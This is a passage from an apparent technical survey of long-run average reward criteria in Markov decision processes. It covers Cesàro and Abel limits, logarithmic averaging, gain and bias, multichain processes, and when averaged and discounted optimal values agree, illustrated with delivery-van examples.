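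An upper limit of v means only that averages above v - ε keep recurring, perhaps with enormous waits in between. The average of the alternating factorial blocks keeps returning close to both 0 and 1, so the blocks rank above a constant reward of 0.99 by the upper limit and below a constant 0.01 by the lower limit. The upper limit makes sense for an agent that can wait for a good moment and stop there. If someone else may stop the agent at any time, the lower limit is the safer measure.

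For costs the roles are reversed, and the upper limit is the guarantee. In *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs*, Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) look for proofs that a system's average cost lies between given bounds. In one example, the system only counts its steps, and its costs follow the doubling blocks with 0s and 1s swapped. Because the average never settles, they bound the lower limit from below and the upper limit from above.

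We could also report both limits as an interval, here from 1/3 to 2/3, and rank one stream above another only if its whole interval is higher. This shows the full range but leaves many pairs unranked, such as the doubling-block stream and a constant 1/2. The rule can even fail to rank a stream above one with a lower reward at every step. If we add 0.1 to every reward in the doubling-block stream, its interval moves to between about 0.43 and 0.77, which overlaps the original interval, so the rule doesn't rank the improved stream higher.

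A further problem is that the lower limit of a combined stream can be higher than the sum of the separate lower limits. Suppose one van's deliveries follow the doubling-block stream, and a second van delivers exactly when the first doesn't. Each stream has a lower limit of 1/3, so the two lower limits add up to 2/3. But together the vans make one delivery at every step, so their combined average is 1. The separate upper limits add up to 4/3, which is too high.

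This can reverse a choice. Suppose a firm has no vans and can choose either the second van or a steady 0.4 deliveries per step. By the lower limit, it should choose the steady deliveries, since the van's lower limit is only 1/3. If the firm already owns the first van, the steady deliveries raise its lower limit from 1/3 to about 0.73, while the second van raises it to 1. The better option therefore depends on what the firm already has, although neither option affects the first van's deliveries. Banach limits are linear rules that assign a value to every bounded stream, so the values of separate streams add, but different Banach limits assign different values to the doubling-block stream.

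### Averaging again

If the averages C_1, C_2, C_3, ... don't converge, it seems natural to average them again. Hölder's repeated averages do this, and they can help when the rewards are unbounded. For example, the Cesàro means of 1, -2, 3, -4, ... don't converge, but the averages of those means converge to 0.

If the averages C_n of a bounded reward stream never settle, averaging them again any finite number of times does not make them settle, because C_n changes too slowly for another round of averaging to cancel its swings. Jordan and colleagues deduce this result from a theorem that Hardy published in 1910.

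To see why, suppose the rewards are between 0 and 1, and let M_n be the average of C_1 to C_n. Suppose M_n converges to L, but C_n keeps returning to values above L + 2ε. Each time it does so, it can fall by at most 1/n per step afterwards, so it stays above L + ε for the next εn steps. The average of C over those steps is then also above L + ε. But we can compute the same average from M as

((n + εn) M_(n+εn) - n M_n) / (εn),

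and this approaches L, because both values of M do. That is a contradiction. The same argument rules out repeated returns to values below L - 2ε, so C_n must converge to L as well.

M_n is also an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it changes just as slowly, and the same argument applies to the averages of M_n and to every later round. The argument doesn't apply to the first round because the rewards themselves can jump by 1 at every step, which is why one round of averaging is enough for the van whose rewards alternate between 1 and 0.

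Averaging a fractional number of times doesn't help either. Cesàro means can be defined for every positive order θ, where θ = 1 is the plain average and a larger θ puts more weight on early rewards. *On fluctuations of eigenvalues of random permutation matrices* (2011) includes the classical result that if a bounded sequence converges under one positive order, it converges to the same limit under all of them.

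Repeated averaging narrows the swings of the doubling-block stream. In the limit, the averages range from 1/3 to 2/3 after one round, from about 0.471 to 0.529 after two, and from about 0.494 to 0.506 after three. Jordan and colleagues show that these intervals shrink to a single point, which by symmetry is 1/2, although no finite number of rounds reaches it. They also describe a stream for which the intervals don't shrink. It begins with one 0, two 1s, nine 0s and forty-eight 1s, and its i-th block is i times as long as all the earlier blocks together. However many times we average it, the results keep returning close to both 0 and 1.

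### Logarithmic averages

Logarithmic averaging gives the reward at step t the weight 1/(t + 1). The mean of the first n rewards is then

(r_0 + r_1/2 + r_2/3 + ... + r_(n-1)/n) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n),

and the denominator grows like ln n. In the doubling-block stream, the k-th block has weights that add up to nearly ln 2 when k is large. Each block therefore counts about as much as the one before, although it is twice as long. The 1s and 0s end up with equal shares, and the logarithmic average is 1/2.

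This works where a second round of plain averaging fails because of how the two methods weight the Cesàro means. We can rewrite the numerator above as

C_1/2 + C_2/3 + ... + C_(n-1)/n + C_n,

so the logarithmic mean is also a mixture of C_1 to C_n. A second plain average gives all of them equal weight, and half of that weight is on the averages from n/2 to n, so the latest swing always has a large influence. The logarithmic mean gives about the same weight to every doubling of n, and the share of any one swing shrinks to nothing as the number of swings grows.

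The logarithmic mean is a mixture of Cesàro means, so its lower and upper limits lie between those of C_n. *Basic thermodynamical formalism for sandwich subshifts* (2024) states this for sets of numbers, which correspond to streams of 0s and 1s. If the Cesàro average exists, then the logarithmic average also exists and equals it. The counterpart of the Abel average uses weights 1/(t + 1)^σ for σ above 1, scaled to add up to 1, and takes the limit as σ approaches 1. According to *Logarithmic moving averages* (2014), a set has a density of this kind exactly when it has a logarithmic density, and the two are equal.

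The logarithmic average can differ from the midpoint between the plain average's lower and upper limits. Suppose the reward is 1 when the step's number, counted from 1, begins with the digit 1, and 0 otherwise. *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ* gives 1/9 and 5/9 as the lower and upper limits of the plain average, so their midpoint is 1/3. The logarithmic average weights step n by 1/n. Between one power of ten and the next, the steps with reward 1 have a total weight of about ln 2 out of ln 10, so the logarithmic average is log_10(2), or about 0.301.

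Logarithmic averaging also gives 1/2 for the alternating factorial blocks and for the stream that defeats repeated averaging. In both, the weight of the nth block grows only like ln n, so no block dominates the average. For the stream of 1s with factorial gaps, logarithmic averaging gives 1, because each gap has a weight of about ln 2 while the weights of the blocks of 1s between the gaps keep growing.

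The mean that gives these values puts half of its total weight on the first 750 steps out of a million. It also converges very slowly. For the doubling-block stream, it can still be about 0.03 too high after a million steps, and halving the error requires squaring the number of steps.

The logarithmic mean can also fail to settle. If each block ends at about the square of the step at which it starts, as with boundaries at 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, each block has twice the logarithmic weight of the one before. The logarithmic mean then swings between 1/3 and 2/3, as the plain mean does when blocks double in length.

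Whether 1/2 is a sensible value for the doubling-block stream depends on what we know about when the run ends. If the run is long and about equally likely to end during any doubling of the number of steps, its expected average reward is close to 1/2. But if an adversary chooses when it ends, the agent can count on an average of only about 1/3.

### Expected rewards and single paths

So far r_t could stand for the expected reward at step t, but averaging expected rewards can hide the fact that the averages in each individual run never settle. Suppose a fair coin, tossed once at the start, decides whether an agent receives the doubling-block stream or its complement. At every step, one stream has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, so the expected reward is always 1/2, and so are its Cesàro and Abel averages. But whichever way the coin lands, the running average of the rewards the agent actually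 receives swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

Haddad, in *Probabilistic Aspects of Computer Science*, defines a lower and an upper average for a single path, and another pair for a policy's expected rewards. In the coin example, the expected value of the path's lower average is 1/3, while the lower average of the expected rewards is 1/2. For bounded rewards, the expected lower average along a path never exceeds the lower average of the expected rewards, by Fatou's lemma. If almost every path has an average, the average of the expected rewards also exists and equals the expected average along a path.

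The expected average may be a figure that no single path comes near. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a file server that gives a user a 2,000 kB/s connection with probability 20% and a 20 kB/s connection otherwise. The expected speed is 416 kB/s, but no user gets that speed. The paper therefore distinguishes between maximising the expected average and maximising the probability that the average along the path stays above a threshold, such as 1,500 kB/s. If the administrator raised the slow speed to 50 kB/s, the expected average would rise to 440 kB/s, but a user's chance of exceeding 1,500 kB/s would still be 20%.

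The expected average makes most sense when many independent copies of an agent run at once and only their total matters. If a firm has a thousand vans and tosses a separate coin for each to choose between the doubling-block stream and its complement, the fleet makes about 500 deliveries at every step. If the firm tosses a single coin for the whole fleet, the expected number is still 500, but the fleet alternates between 1,000 deliveries per step and none, in periods that keep doubling in length.

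## When does a fixed policy have a long-run average?

A stationary policy in a process with finitely many states always has a long-run average reward, called its gain. Its expected rewards may cycle forever, but they can't alternate between high and low values over longer and longer blocks of time, which could keep the average from converging. That can happen only if the policy changes over time or the process has infinitely many states.

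### Powers of the transition matrix

A stationary policy fixes the probabilities of moving between states, and they are the same at every step. Let P be the matrix of these probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, so every row adds up to 1. The entry of P^t in row s and column s' is the probability that an agent starting in s is in s' after t steps. Let r list the expected reward in each state. Then P^t r lists the expected reward at step t for each starting state, so we can average the expected rewards over n steps by averaging the first n powers of P and multiplying the result by r.

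For the van, P swaps the depot and the customer's door, so it has 0s on the diagonal and 1s off it. Its even powers are the identity matrix I and its odd powers equal P, so the powers never converge. But the average of the first n powers approaches the matrix whose four entries are all 1/2 as n grows. Multiplying that limit by r = (1, 0) gives a gain of 1/2 from both states.

Let Q_n = (I + P + ... + P^(n-1))/n. The limit matrix P* is the limit of Q_n as n grows, and the gain is g = P* r. The entry P*(s, s') is the expected long-run share of steps that an agent starting in s spends in s'. These shares don't depend on the rewards, so the same matrix gives the policy's gain under any reward function. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses such shares to evaluate policies on several costs at once.

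### Why the averages converge

P Q_n is the average of the powers from P to P^n, while Q_n is the average of the powers from I to P^(n-1). Only the end terms differ, so

P Q_n - Q_n = (P^n - I)/n,

and no entry on the right is larger than 1/n in size. *Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation for Markov Chains via Minimal Peripheral Quotients* (2026) uses this identity to show that one more step leaves a long-run average unchanged. The same identity holds for Q_n P.

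All entries of Q_n are between 0 and 1, so some subsequence of Q_n converges to a matrix X, and the identity gives PX = X and XP = X. If another subsequence converges to a matrix Y, then PY = Y too. Every power of P therefore leaves Y unchanged, so Q_n Y = Y for every n. Taking the limit along the subsequence for X gives XY = Y. Since XP = X, we also have X Q_n = X for every n, and taking the limit along the subsequence for Y gives XY = X. So X = Y, and the whole sequence Q_n converges.

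*The limit of binomial means of a sequence* (2014) proves the theorem by first removing the cycling. It replaces P with (P + I)/2, which describes an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step and moves only on heads. The powers of this matrix converge to P*. For the van, every entry of (P + I)/2 is already 1/2.

Frobenius's theorem, applied to each entry of P^t separately, shows that the Abel means

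(1 - γ)(I + γP + γ^2 P^2 + ...)

also approach P* as γ approaches 1.

We could also start from the Abel means. The infinite sum is the inverse of I - γP, so each entry of the Abel mean is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses this fact. Each entry is also between 0 and 1, and a ratio of polynomials that stays bounded near γ = 1 must approach a limit there. Hardy and Littlewood's theorem then implies that Q_n has the same limit. For the van, the entries are 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ). The Abel mean of the doubling-block stream can't be a ratio of polynomials, because it keeps oscillating as γ approaches 1. So no stationary policy in a finite process has that stream as its expected rewards.

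### Gain and bias

The van's gain is 1/2 from both states, but a van that starts at the depot makes its first delivery one step sooner. The bias measures this head start. From the depot, the rewards minus the gain are 1/2, -1/2, 1/2, -1/2, and so on, so their running totals alternate between 1/2 and 0. These totals have no limit, but their Cesàro average is 1/4, so the bias of the depot is 1/4. From the customer's door, the totals alternate between -1/2 and 0, so the bias is -1/4.

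Abel's method gives the same values. From the depot, the discounted excess is (1 - γ + γ^2 - ...)/2 = 1/(2(1 + γ)), which approaches 1/4 as γ approaches 1. This limit is the depot's bias, and it equals half the Abel sum of Grandi's series.

Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, define the bias as the Cesàro average of these running totals, and remark that the averaging is unnecessary for aperiodic chains. A chain is aperiodic if, for each state to which the agent keeps returning, the possible return times have no common divisor above 1. The van can return to a place only after an even number of steps, so its period is 2. Suppose instead that the van stays where it is with probability q at each step, with reward still 1 at the depot and 0 at the customer's door. For any q strictly between 0 and 1, the total excess from the depot converges to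 1/(4(1 - q)). As q goes to 0, this approaches 1/4, which is the averaged value for the original van.

We don't have to add up the excess to find the bias. According to Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, the bias h is the only solution of

g + h = r + Ph and P* h = 0,

and equals (I - P + P*)^(-1) (r - g). The matrix I - P alone has no inverse, because it turns every constant list into zeros. For the van, I - P + P* has 3/2 on the diagonal and -1/2 off it. Its inverse has 3/4 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it, and multiplying this by r - g = (1/2, -1/2) gives (1/4, -1/4).

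The equation for h also shows how fast the average converges. Since PP* = P*, we have Pg = g. Multiplying the equation by P^t therefore gives P^t r = g + P^t h - P^(t+1) h, and when we add this up over the first n steps, everything cancels except

total expected reward = ng + h - P^n h.

Dividing by n shows that C_n differs from the gain by at most 1/n times the spread of h, which is its largest entry minus its smallest. The van's bias has a spread of 1/2, which gives the error bound of 1/(2n) we already know.

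### Discounted totals when γ is close to 1

The same cancellation works for the discounted total, r + γPr + γ^2 P^2 r + .... It equals

g/(1 - γ) + h - P (1 - γ)(h + γPh + γ^2 P^2 h + ...).

The last term contains an Abel mean, which approaches P* h = 0. So, as γ approaches 1,

discounted total = gain/(1 - γ) + bias + a term that vanishes.

Dewanto and Gallagher trace this expansion to Blackwell's 1962 paper. In 1969 Arthur Veinott used the full series, in which the vanishing term is a sum of powers of (1 - γ)/γ. For the van, the vanishing term is (1 - γ)/(4(1 + γ)) from the depot and -(1 - γ)/(4(1 + γ)) from the customer's door.

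| γ | Discounted total from the depot | Gain/(1 - γ) + bias | Discounted total from the customer's door | Gain/(1 - γ) + bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.2632 | 5.25 | 4.7368 | 4.75 |
| 0.99 | 50.2513 | 50.25 | 49.7487 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 500.2501 | 500.25 | 499.7499 | 499.75 |

Multiplying the expansion by 1 - γ shows that the Abel mean differs from the gain by about (1 - γ) times the bias. A large bias can therefore outweigh a difference in gain unless γ is very close to 1. Suppose one policy has a gain of 0.5 and no bias, and another has a gain of 0.49 and a bias of 10. The second policy has the larger discounted total until γ reaches about 0.999, where 0.01/(1 - γ) equals 10.

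### Gains that depend on the starting state

A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent can't leave and in which it can reach any state from any other. All other states are transient, meaning that the agent eventually leaves them for good. A chain is unichain if it has a single recurrent class, with or without transient states, and multichain if it has more than one. A Markov decision process is unichain if every stationary policy produces a unichain chain, and multichain otherwise. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that some authors use "multichain" loosely for any process.

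In a unichain process, all rows of P* are the same, so each policy's gain is the same from every starting state. With two recurrent classes, the gain can depend on the starting state. Suppose a new van waits for one step without reward and is then permanently assigned to a route. The route is busy with probability 0.4 and earns 1 at every step; otherwise it is idle and earns nothing. Wang and Atia use a chain with these numbers in one of their test models.

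| Starting state | Share of time on the idle route | Share of time on the busy route | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | -0.4 |
| Idle route | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Busy route | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gain from the waiting state follows a general formula, which Schweitzer and Federgruen (1977) state in *The Asymptotic Behavior of Undiscounted Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems*. The gain from a state is the probability of ending up in each recurrent class times the average reward within that class, summed over all recurrent classes.

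Each van's average converges, though never to 0.4. In a finite chain with a stationary policy, the average reward along almost every run converges to the average of the recurrent class that the agent enters.

If the agent has some control over which class it enters, a mistake can be permanent. In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) mention a robot that goes down a steep slope and can't climb back up. They argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is a multichain problem.

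A multichain process need not be unforgiving, though. Suppose the original van can also stay where it is, earning 0 at the depot and 0.2 at the customer's door. The policy "always stay" has two recurrent classes, with gains of 0 and 0.2, so the process is multichain. But the van can always start driving again, so the best gain is 1/2 from both states.

The gain can also jump when a probability changes slightly. In another of Wang and Atia's examples, an agent receives a reward of 0 per step until it moves, with probability ε per step, to a state where it receives 1 per step forever. The gain is 1 for every positive ε and 0 when ε is zero. The bias of the starting state is -1/ε, so convergence is very slow when ε is tiny. At ε = 0.001, the average reward is about 0.37 over 1,000 steps and 0.90 over 10,000, and the Abel mean at γ = 0.999 is 0.50. The agent has about a 61% chance of not moving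 in the first 500 steps, and an engineer who watched such a run might conclude that the gain is 0.

Such jumps matter to anyone who adjusts a policy gradually. Lee and Ryu show that the gain varies continuously among policies that give every action a positive probability, so it can jump only where some action's probability falls to zero.

### Policies and processes without an average

A policy that changes over time may have no gain, even in a process with one state. Bishop and colleagues consider such a process with two actions, one yielding a reward of 1 and the other 0. If the policy chooses the first action with probability u_t at each step t, its expected rewards are u_0, u_1, u_2, .... These can be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, including the doubling-block stream and the alternating factorial blocks, so every possible pattern of the four limits occurs in this process.

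A policy without a long-run average needs unlimited memory. If an agent has only finitely many memory settings, we can treat each combination of state and setting as a state in a larger process. That process is still finite and the policy is stationary in it, so the long-run average exists. For example, a policy that switches actions at steps 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on needs a counter that can grow without bound.

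Some researchers exclude policies whose long-run average may not exist. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) allows policies that depend on the whole history, but defines its objective only for those under which the average frequencies of states and actions converge.

With infinitely many states, the state can encode the time step. Bishop and colleagues number the states 0, 1, 2, ... and allow a single action, which moves the agent from state x to state x + 1 and yields reward u_x. The only policy is stationary, yet its rewards can again be any stream.

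The limit matrix no longer gives the long-run average here. Over the first n steps, an agent starting in state 0 spends a share 1/n of its time in each of the first n states. Each share goes to 0 as n grows, so P* is all zeros and P* r is 0, even if every reward is 1. This can't happen with finitely many states, because the shares add up to 1 for every n, and the limit of a finite sum is the sum of the limits.

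### The best achievable value

The lower and upper Cesàro and Abel limits give four criteria for judging a policy. The best value under each criterion is the highest value that policies can achieve or come arbitrarily close to, including policies that change over time. In a process with finitely many states, this best value is the same for all four criteria. Bishop and colleagues credit this result to a 1980 paper by Eugene Feinberg, which places no restriction on the set of actions. Evgenii Dynkin and Alexander Yushkevich had already shown that the four criteria agree for each stationary policy.

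When there are finitely many actions and the best gain g is the same from every state, the proof is short. We can then find a list h, with an entry for each state, such that

g + h(s) = the largest value, over all actions, of the reward plus the expected h of the next state.

Whatever action the agent takes, its reward plus the expected h of the next state is at most g + h(s). Adding this up over n steps shows that no policy can earn an expected total of more than ng plus the spread of h. For the van that may also stay put, g = 1/2 and h = (1/4, -1/4) satisfy the equation, so its expected total is at most n/2 + 1/2. The upper limit of its average therefore cannot exceed 1/2, even if the policy uses memory or varies its actions over time. The stationary policy of always driving achieves 1/2 by the lower limit, so all four best values equal 1/2. If the best gain depends on the starting state,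 we need a second equation, which Yu and Heidt also give, to ensure that no action raises the expected best gain of the next state.

*Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* also covers infinite sets of actions. It proves that in any process with finitely many states, the best n-step average converges to some value v, and that for every ε > 0 some policy averages at least v - ε over every sufficiently long run. The first result implies that no policy has an upper limit above v, and the second that there are policies with lower limits as close to v as we like. The Abel limits lie between the Cesàro ones, so the best value is v whichever of the four limits we use.

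An analyst who only wants the best value in a finite-state process can therefore use whichever criterion is most convenient. If there are also finitely many actions, the analyst can consider only stationary policies. According to Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk (2012), in *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, Cyrus Derman proved that one of these policies is always optimal.

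With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal policy. In an example from *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming*, an agent in a state that pays 0 picks a number α from 0 to 1/2 at each step. With probability α it moves to a state that pays 1 forever, and with probability α^2 to one that pays -1 forever. If it always picks the same positive α, its gain is (1 - α)/(1 + α), or about 0.82 for α = 0.1 and 0.98 for α = 0.01. The best value is 1, but no policy achieves it, because any positive α risks getting stuck at -1, and if α is always 0 the agent never leaves. Bishop and colleagues note that in other processes, stationary policies don't even come arbitrarily close to the best value from every state.

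The criteria can also have the same best value but different optimal policies. In the one-state process, the best value is 1 under all four. A policy that follows the alternating factorial blocks has upper limits of 1, so it is optimal under either upper criterion, but its lower limits are 0, the worst possible value. Anyone evaluating a particular policy that changes over time, such as that of an agent that is still learning, therefore has to say which limit they mean.

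The result also does not imply that a rule that is good for a long but finite run will be good forever. Schweitzer and Federgruen study the best total over n steps minus n times the best gain. This difference stays bounded but may cycle without converging, as it does for the original van, where it alternates between 1/2 and 0 from the depot. They cite an example by Lanery in which, because of such cycling, a rule that is optimal for the next step when many steps remain fails to maximise the gain if the agent follows it forever.

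## Do the two averages still agree when an agent is choosing?

The two averages do not always agree when an agent is choosing. If there are infinitely many states, the best average over n steps and the best discounted average can approach different numbers, even though Hardy and Littlewood's theorem still holds for every stream the agent could choose. The two limits agree if either best value converges at a speed that we can bound for all starting states at once. Other conditions guarantee agreement for particular kinds of problem.

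### Choosing a stream for each horizon

Let V_n(s) be the n-stage value of state s, the highest average reward over n steps that an agent starting in s can achieve or come arbitrarily close to. Let V_γ(s) be the discounted value, which uses the Abel mean at γ instead. The best stream can change with n, so V_1(s), V_2(s), ... need not be the Cesàro means of any one stream, and a theorem about single streams doesn't apply to them.

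Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin gave an example of this in 1992. In a simple version, the agent chooses a whole number n at the start, then receives a reward of 0 for n steps, 1 for the next n steps, and 0 forever after. The agent is like someone who trains for n steps, works for n steps and then retires.

If only the first N steps matter and N is even, the agent should choose n = N/2, which gives an average of 1/2. It can't do better, because it never has more ones than zeros. For odd N the best average is (N - 1)/(2N), so V_N approaches 1/2.

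With discounting, choosing n gives a value of γ^n - γ^(2n), or x - x^2 with x = γ^n. This is at most 1/4, reached at x = 1/2. As γ approaches 1, we can choose whole numbers n so that γ^n approaches 1/2, and V_γ therefore approaches 1/4.

| What the agent maximises | Best n | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 100 steps | 50 | 0.50 |
| Average over 10,000 steps | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Abel mean at γ = 0.99 | 69 | 0.25 |
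| Abel mean at γ = 0.9999 | 6,931 | 0.25 |
| Long-run average | any | 0 |

Whatever n the agent chooses, its rewards stop after 2n steps, so the Cesàro and Abel averages of the stream it receives are both 0.

The discounted value is lower than the n-stage value because an Abel mean is a mixture of Cesàro means of many lengths. Each choice of n reaches an average of 1/2 at only one length, 2n, and the mixture also includes all the lengths at which it does worse. More generally, no stream from s has a Cesàro mean C_n above V_n(s), so

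V_γ(s) ≤ w_1 V_1(s) + w_2 V_2(s) + w_3 V_3(s) + ...,

where w_n is the weight of C_n in the mixture. If both limits exist, the discounted one is therefore never the larger. It is also never smaller than the lower limit of any single stream's average. In the training problem, these three quantities are 1/4, 1/2 and 0.

The two limits can differ even if the agent has only two actions. For example, it could choose at each step whether to keep training or start work, with the number of steps trained so far as its state. But there must be infinitely many states, because with finitely many the two limits are equal.

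### Convergence at one speed for all states

Lehrer and Sorin also proved that uniform convergence rules out such a difference. If V_n(s) converges to a limit V(s) uniformly over all starting states s, then V_γ(s) converges uniformly to the same limit, and the converse also holds. Uniformly means that for every ε > 0 there is a single N such that V_n(s) is within ε of V(s) for every n ≥ N and every s. The limit may still differ from state to state.

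The training problem violates this condition. An agent that has chosen n and just finished training is about to receive n ones, so V_N is 1 for every N up to n, but its limit is 0 because the ones run out. For any N, there are states with n > N, where V_N differs from its limit by 1. The discounted value of such a state is 1 - γ^n, which is also close to 1 when n is large enough.

*A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control* (Oliu Barton and Vigeral, 2010) proves the theorem for continuous time by adapting Lehrer and Sorin's argument. The same steps work for rewards between 0 and 1 received one at a time. The proof uses the mixture inequality and the fact that the limit value never rises as the agent moves. If the agent can get from s to s' in k steps, then V(s) is at least V(s'), because those k steps hardly affect a long average.

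Suppose V_n converges uniformly to V. The mixture inequality then prevents V_γ from staying above V by any fixed amount as γ approaches 1. To show that it can't stay below V either, we need a single stream with a high average reward at many lengths. We take a nearly optimal stream for n steps and cut it at step m. By uniform convergence, the remaining n - m steps average at most slightly more than the limit value of the state reached at the cut, which is at most V(s). Since all n steps average about V(s), the first m must average nearly that much too. If n is large enough for the errors in V_n, V_(n-m) and the choice of stream to be at most ε^2/3 each, then C_m is at least V(s) - ε for every m from εn to (1 - ε)n. We then choose γ so that 1/(1 - γ) = n√ε. When ε is small, nearly all the weight in the Abel mean is on those lengths, so the stream has an Abel mean close to V(s).

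We need uniformity because the state at the cut changes with n. In the training problem, the best stream for n steps is n/2 zeros followed by n/2 ones. If we cut it in the middle, the remaining steps average 1, even though the limit value of the state at the cut is 0. The first half can therefore average 0 while the whole stream still averages 1/2.

*Asymptotic properties of optimal trajectories in dynamic programming* (2010) develops this step into a separate result. Under uniform convergence, if a stream is nearly optimal for a long horizon, its average is already close to V(s) after any fixed fraction of that horizon, such as a tenth.

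For the converse, suppose V_γ converges uniformly to V. If V_n(s) were above V(s) + ε for some very large n, we could take a nearly optimal stream and find the last step L at which its running average was no higher than V(s) + ε/2. Every stretch that starts at L and ends by step n must average more than V(s) + ε/2, because otherwise the running average would fall back to that level or below. A running average changes slowly, so L must come well before n. For a suitable γ, the discounted value at L would be clearly above V(s), which is impossible because the limit value V never rises along a stream.

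If V_n(s) were below V(s) - ε instead, every stream from s would have low Cesàro means at all lengths slightly below n. At γ = 1 - 1/n, those lengths have a fixed share of the weight. By the previous step, the means at other long lengths can't be high enough to compensate, so V_γ(s) would be too low.

Uniform convergence is sufficient for the limits to agree, but not necessary. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* describes a process with only one possible reward stream, whose k-th block has k ones followed by k zeros. The Cesàro and Abel averages both tend to 1/2 from every state, but the convergence is not uniform, because they can take arbitrarily long to approach 1/2 when the agent starts at the beginning of a long block of ones.

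### Other patient weightings

Plain averaging and discounting are only two ways to weight the steps. Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, allows any non-negative weights θ_0, θ_1, θ_2, ... that add up to 1. He measures their impatience by the total variation,

TV(θ) = |θ_1 - θ_0| + |θ_2 - θ_1| + |θ_3 - θ_2| + ....

In the plain average over n steps, the weights change by a total of 1/n, because they change only once, when they drop from 1/n to 0. In the Abel mean, they change by a total of 1 - γ.

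It isn't enough to require that no single step has much weight, as the van that alternates between 1 and 0 shows. If we give weight 1/k to each of the first k even-numbered steps, the van's value from the depot is 1, and if we use the odd-numbered steps instead, it is 0. The largest weight is 1/k in both cases, but the total variation is close to 2, the highest possible, because the weights alternate between 1/k and 0.

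Renault finds the only number that the values can converge to uniformly as the total variation goes to 0. Suppose the agent makes m moves that don't count, and we then apply the weights θ to the rewards that follow. Let V_(m,θ)(s) be the best value it can achieve in this way. The only possible limit is

V*(s) = inf over θ of sup over m of V_(m,θ)(s).

V* is the agent's value under the least favourable weighting, when it can first take as long as it likes to get into a good position for that weighting. For any sequence of weightings whose total variation tends to zero, the value functions converge uniformly to V* exactly when they form a totally bounded set. That is, for every ε > 0, we can pick finitely many of them such that each of the others is within ε of one of these in every state. This always holds when there are finitely many states, so the values converge to V* for every such sequence.

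In the training problem, V* is 1 at the start, which is higher than both limits, 1/2 and 1/4. For any weighting, the agent can train long enough during the uncounted moves to then receive a reward of 1 on every step with appreciable weight.

The plain and discounted values can agree with each other but differ from the value under another patient weighting. In one of Renault's examples, the agent can abandon its current round at any time and start a new one with a new n. Counting from the start, it still can't receive more ones than zeros, but it can average 1/2 by choosing n = 1 repeatedly. The plain and discounted values therefore both approach 1/2. But suppose we give no weight to the first k steps and weight 1/k to each of the next k. This weighting has a total variation of only 2/k, so it is patient when k is large. An agent that chooses n = k then gets a value of 1, because all its zeros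 fall in the steps with no weight.

This can happen because the weight rises at step k. A weighting that never rises is a mixture of plain averages, so the mixture inequality keeps the value at or below 1/2 in the limit.

The n-stage values in this example don't converge uniformly. Renault asks whether uniform convergence of the n-stage values implies that the values under every patient weighting converge to the same limit. He proves that it does when the agent has no choices to make. If the average over N steps is within ε of its limit from every state, the value under any weighting θ is within N·TV(θ) + ε of that limit.

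### One plan for every long horizon

An agent can plan for a horizon it knows, but often it knows only that the run will be long. A problem has a uniform value v from a given state if V_n converges to v and, for every ε > 0, the agent has a single plan that averages at least v - ε over every sufficiently long run. "Uniform" here means across horizons, whereas in Lehrer and Sorin's theorem it means across starting states. The training problem has no uniform value from its starting state, because V_n approaches 1/2 but the average under any one plan goes to 0.

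In 1987 Jean-François Mertens asked whether uniform convergence of V_n over starting states guarantees a uniform value. *Asymptotic properties in dynamic programming* (Monderer and Sorin, 1993) and *Discounting versus Averaging in Dynamic Programming* (Lehrer and Monderer, 1994) give examples in which it doesn't. An agent in such a problem can do nearly as well as V for any long horizon it knows in advance, but no single plan does so for all long horizons.

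*Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* proves a positive result, and the proof helps to explain the difficulty. It builds the plan from blocks, each with a preparatory stretch, which may earn no reward, followed by a much longer productive one. Wherever the run ends within a productive stretch, the average reward since that stretch began is high. The overall average must also stay high if the run ends during the next preparation, so each productive stretch has to be much longer than any preparation that could follow it. We can ensure this only if we can bound the length of the next preparation in advance. Without a bound, the preparation might last as long as everything before it, and the average could fall by half.

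To obtain the bound, the paper considers an agent that prepares for m steps and then receives the lowest of its average rewards over the next 1, 2, ..., n steps. Each m and n gives a best achievable payoff as a function of the starting state. If these functions form a totally bounded set, there is a uniform value from every state.

A simpler condition implies this one and also makes the values under every patient weighting converge to V*. It requires that, for every ε > 0, finitely many balls of radius ε cover the set of states, that the reward be a uniformly continuous function of the state, and that the transitions be non-expansive. Non-expansive means that for any two states and any move from one, some move from the other leaves the resulting states no further apart than the original two.

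If a uniform value exists, the discounted values also converge to it, and for every ε > 0 a single plan is within ε of optimal for every γ close enough to 1. *One simple remark concerning the uniform value* (2018) proves that if either the Cesàro or the Abel values converge uniformly over states, any strategy that is uniformly optimal for that family is also uniformly optimal for the other.

### Optimal for every γ near 1, but not on average

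A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. With finitely many states and actions, every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the long-run average, as *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) notes. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, showed that this can fail with countably many states, even with finitely many actions and bounded rewards.

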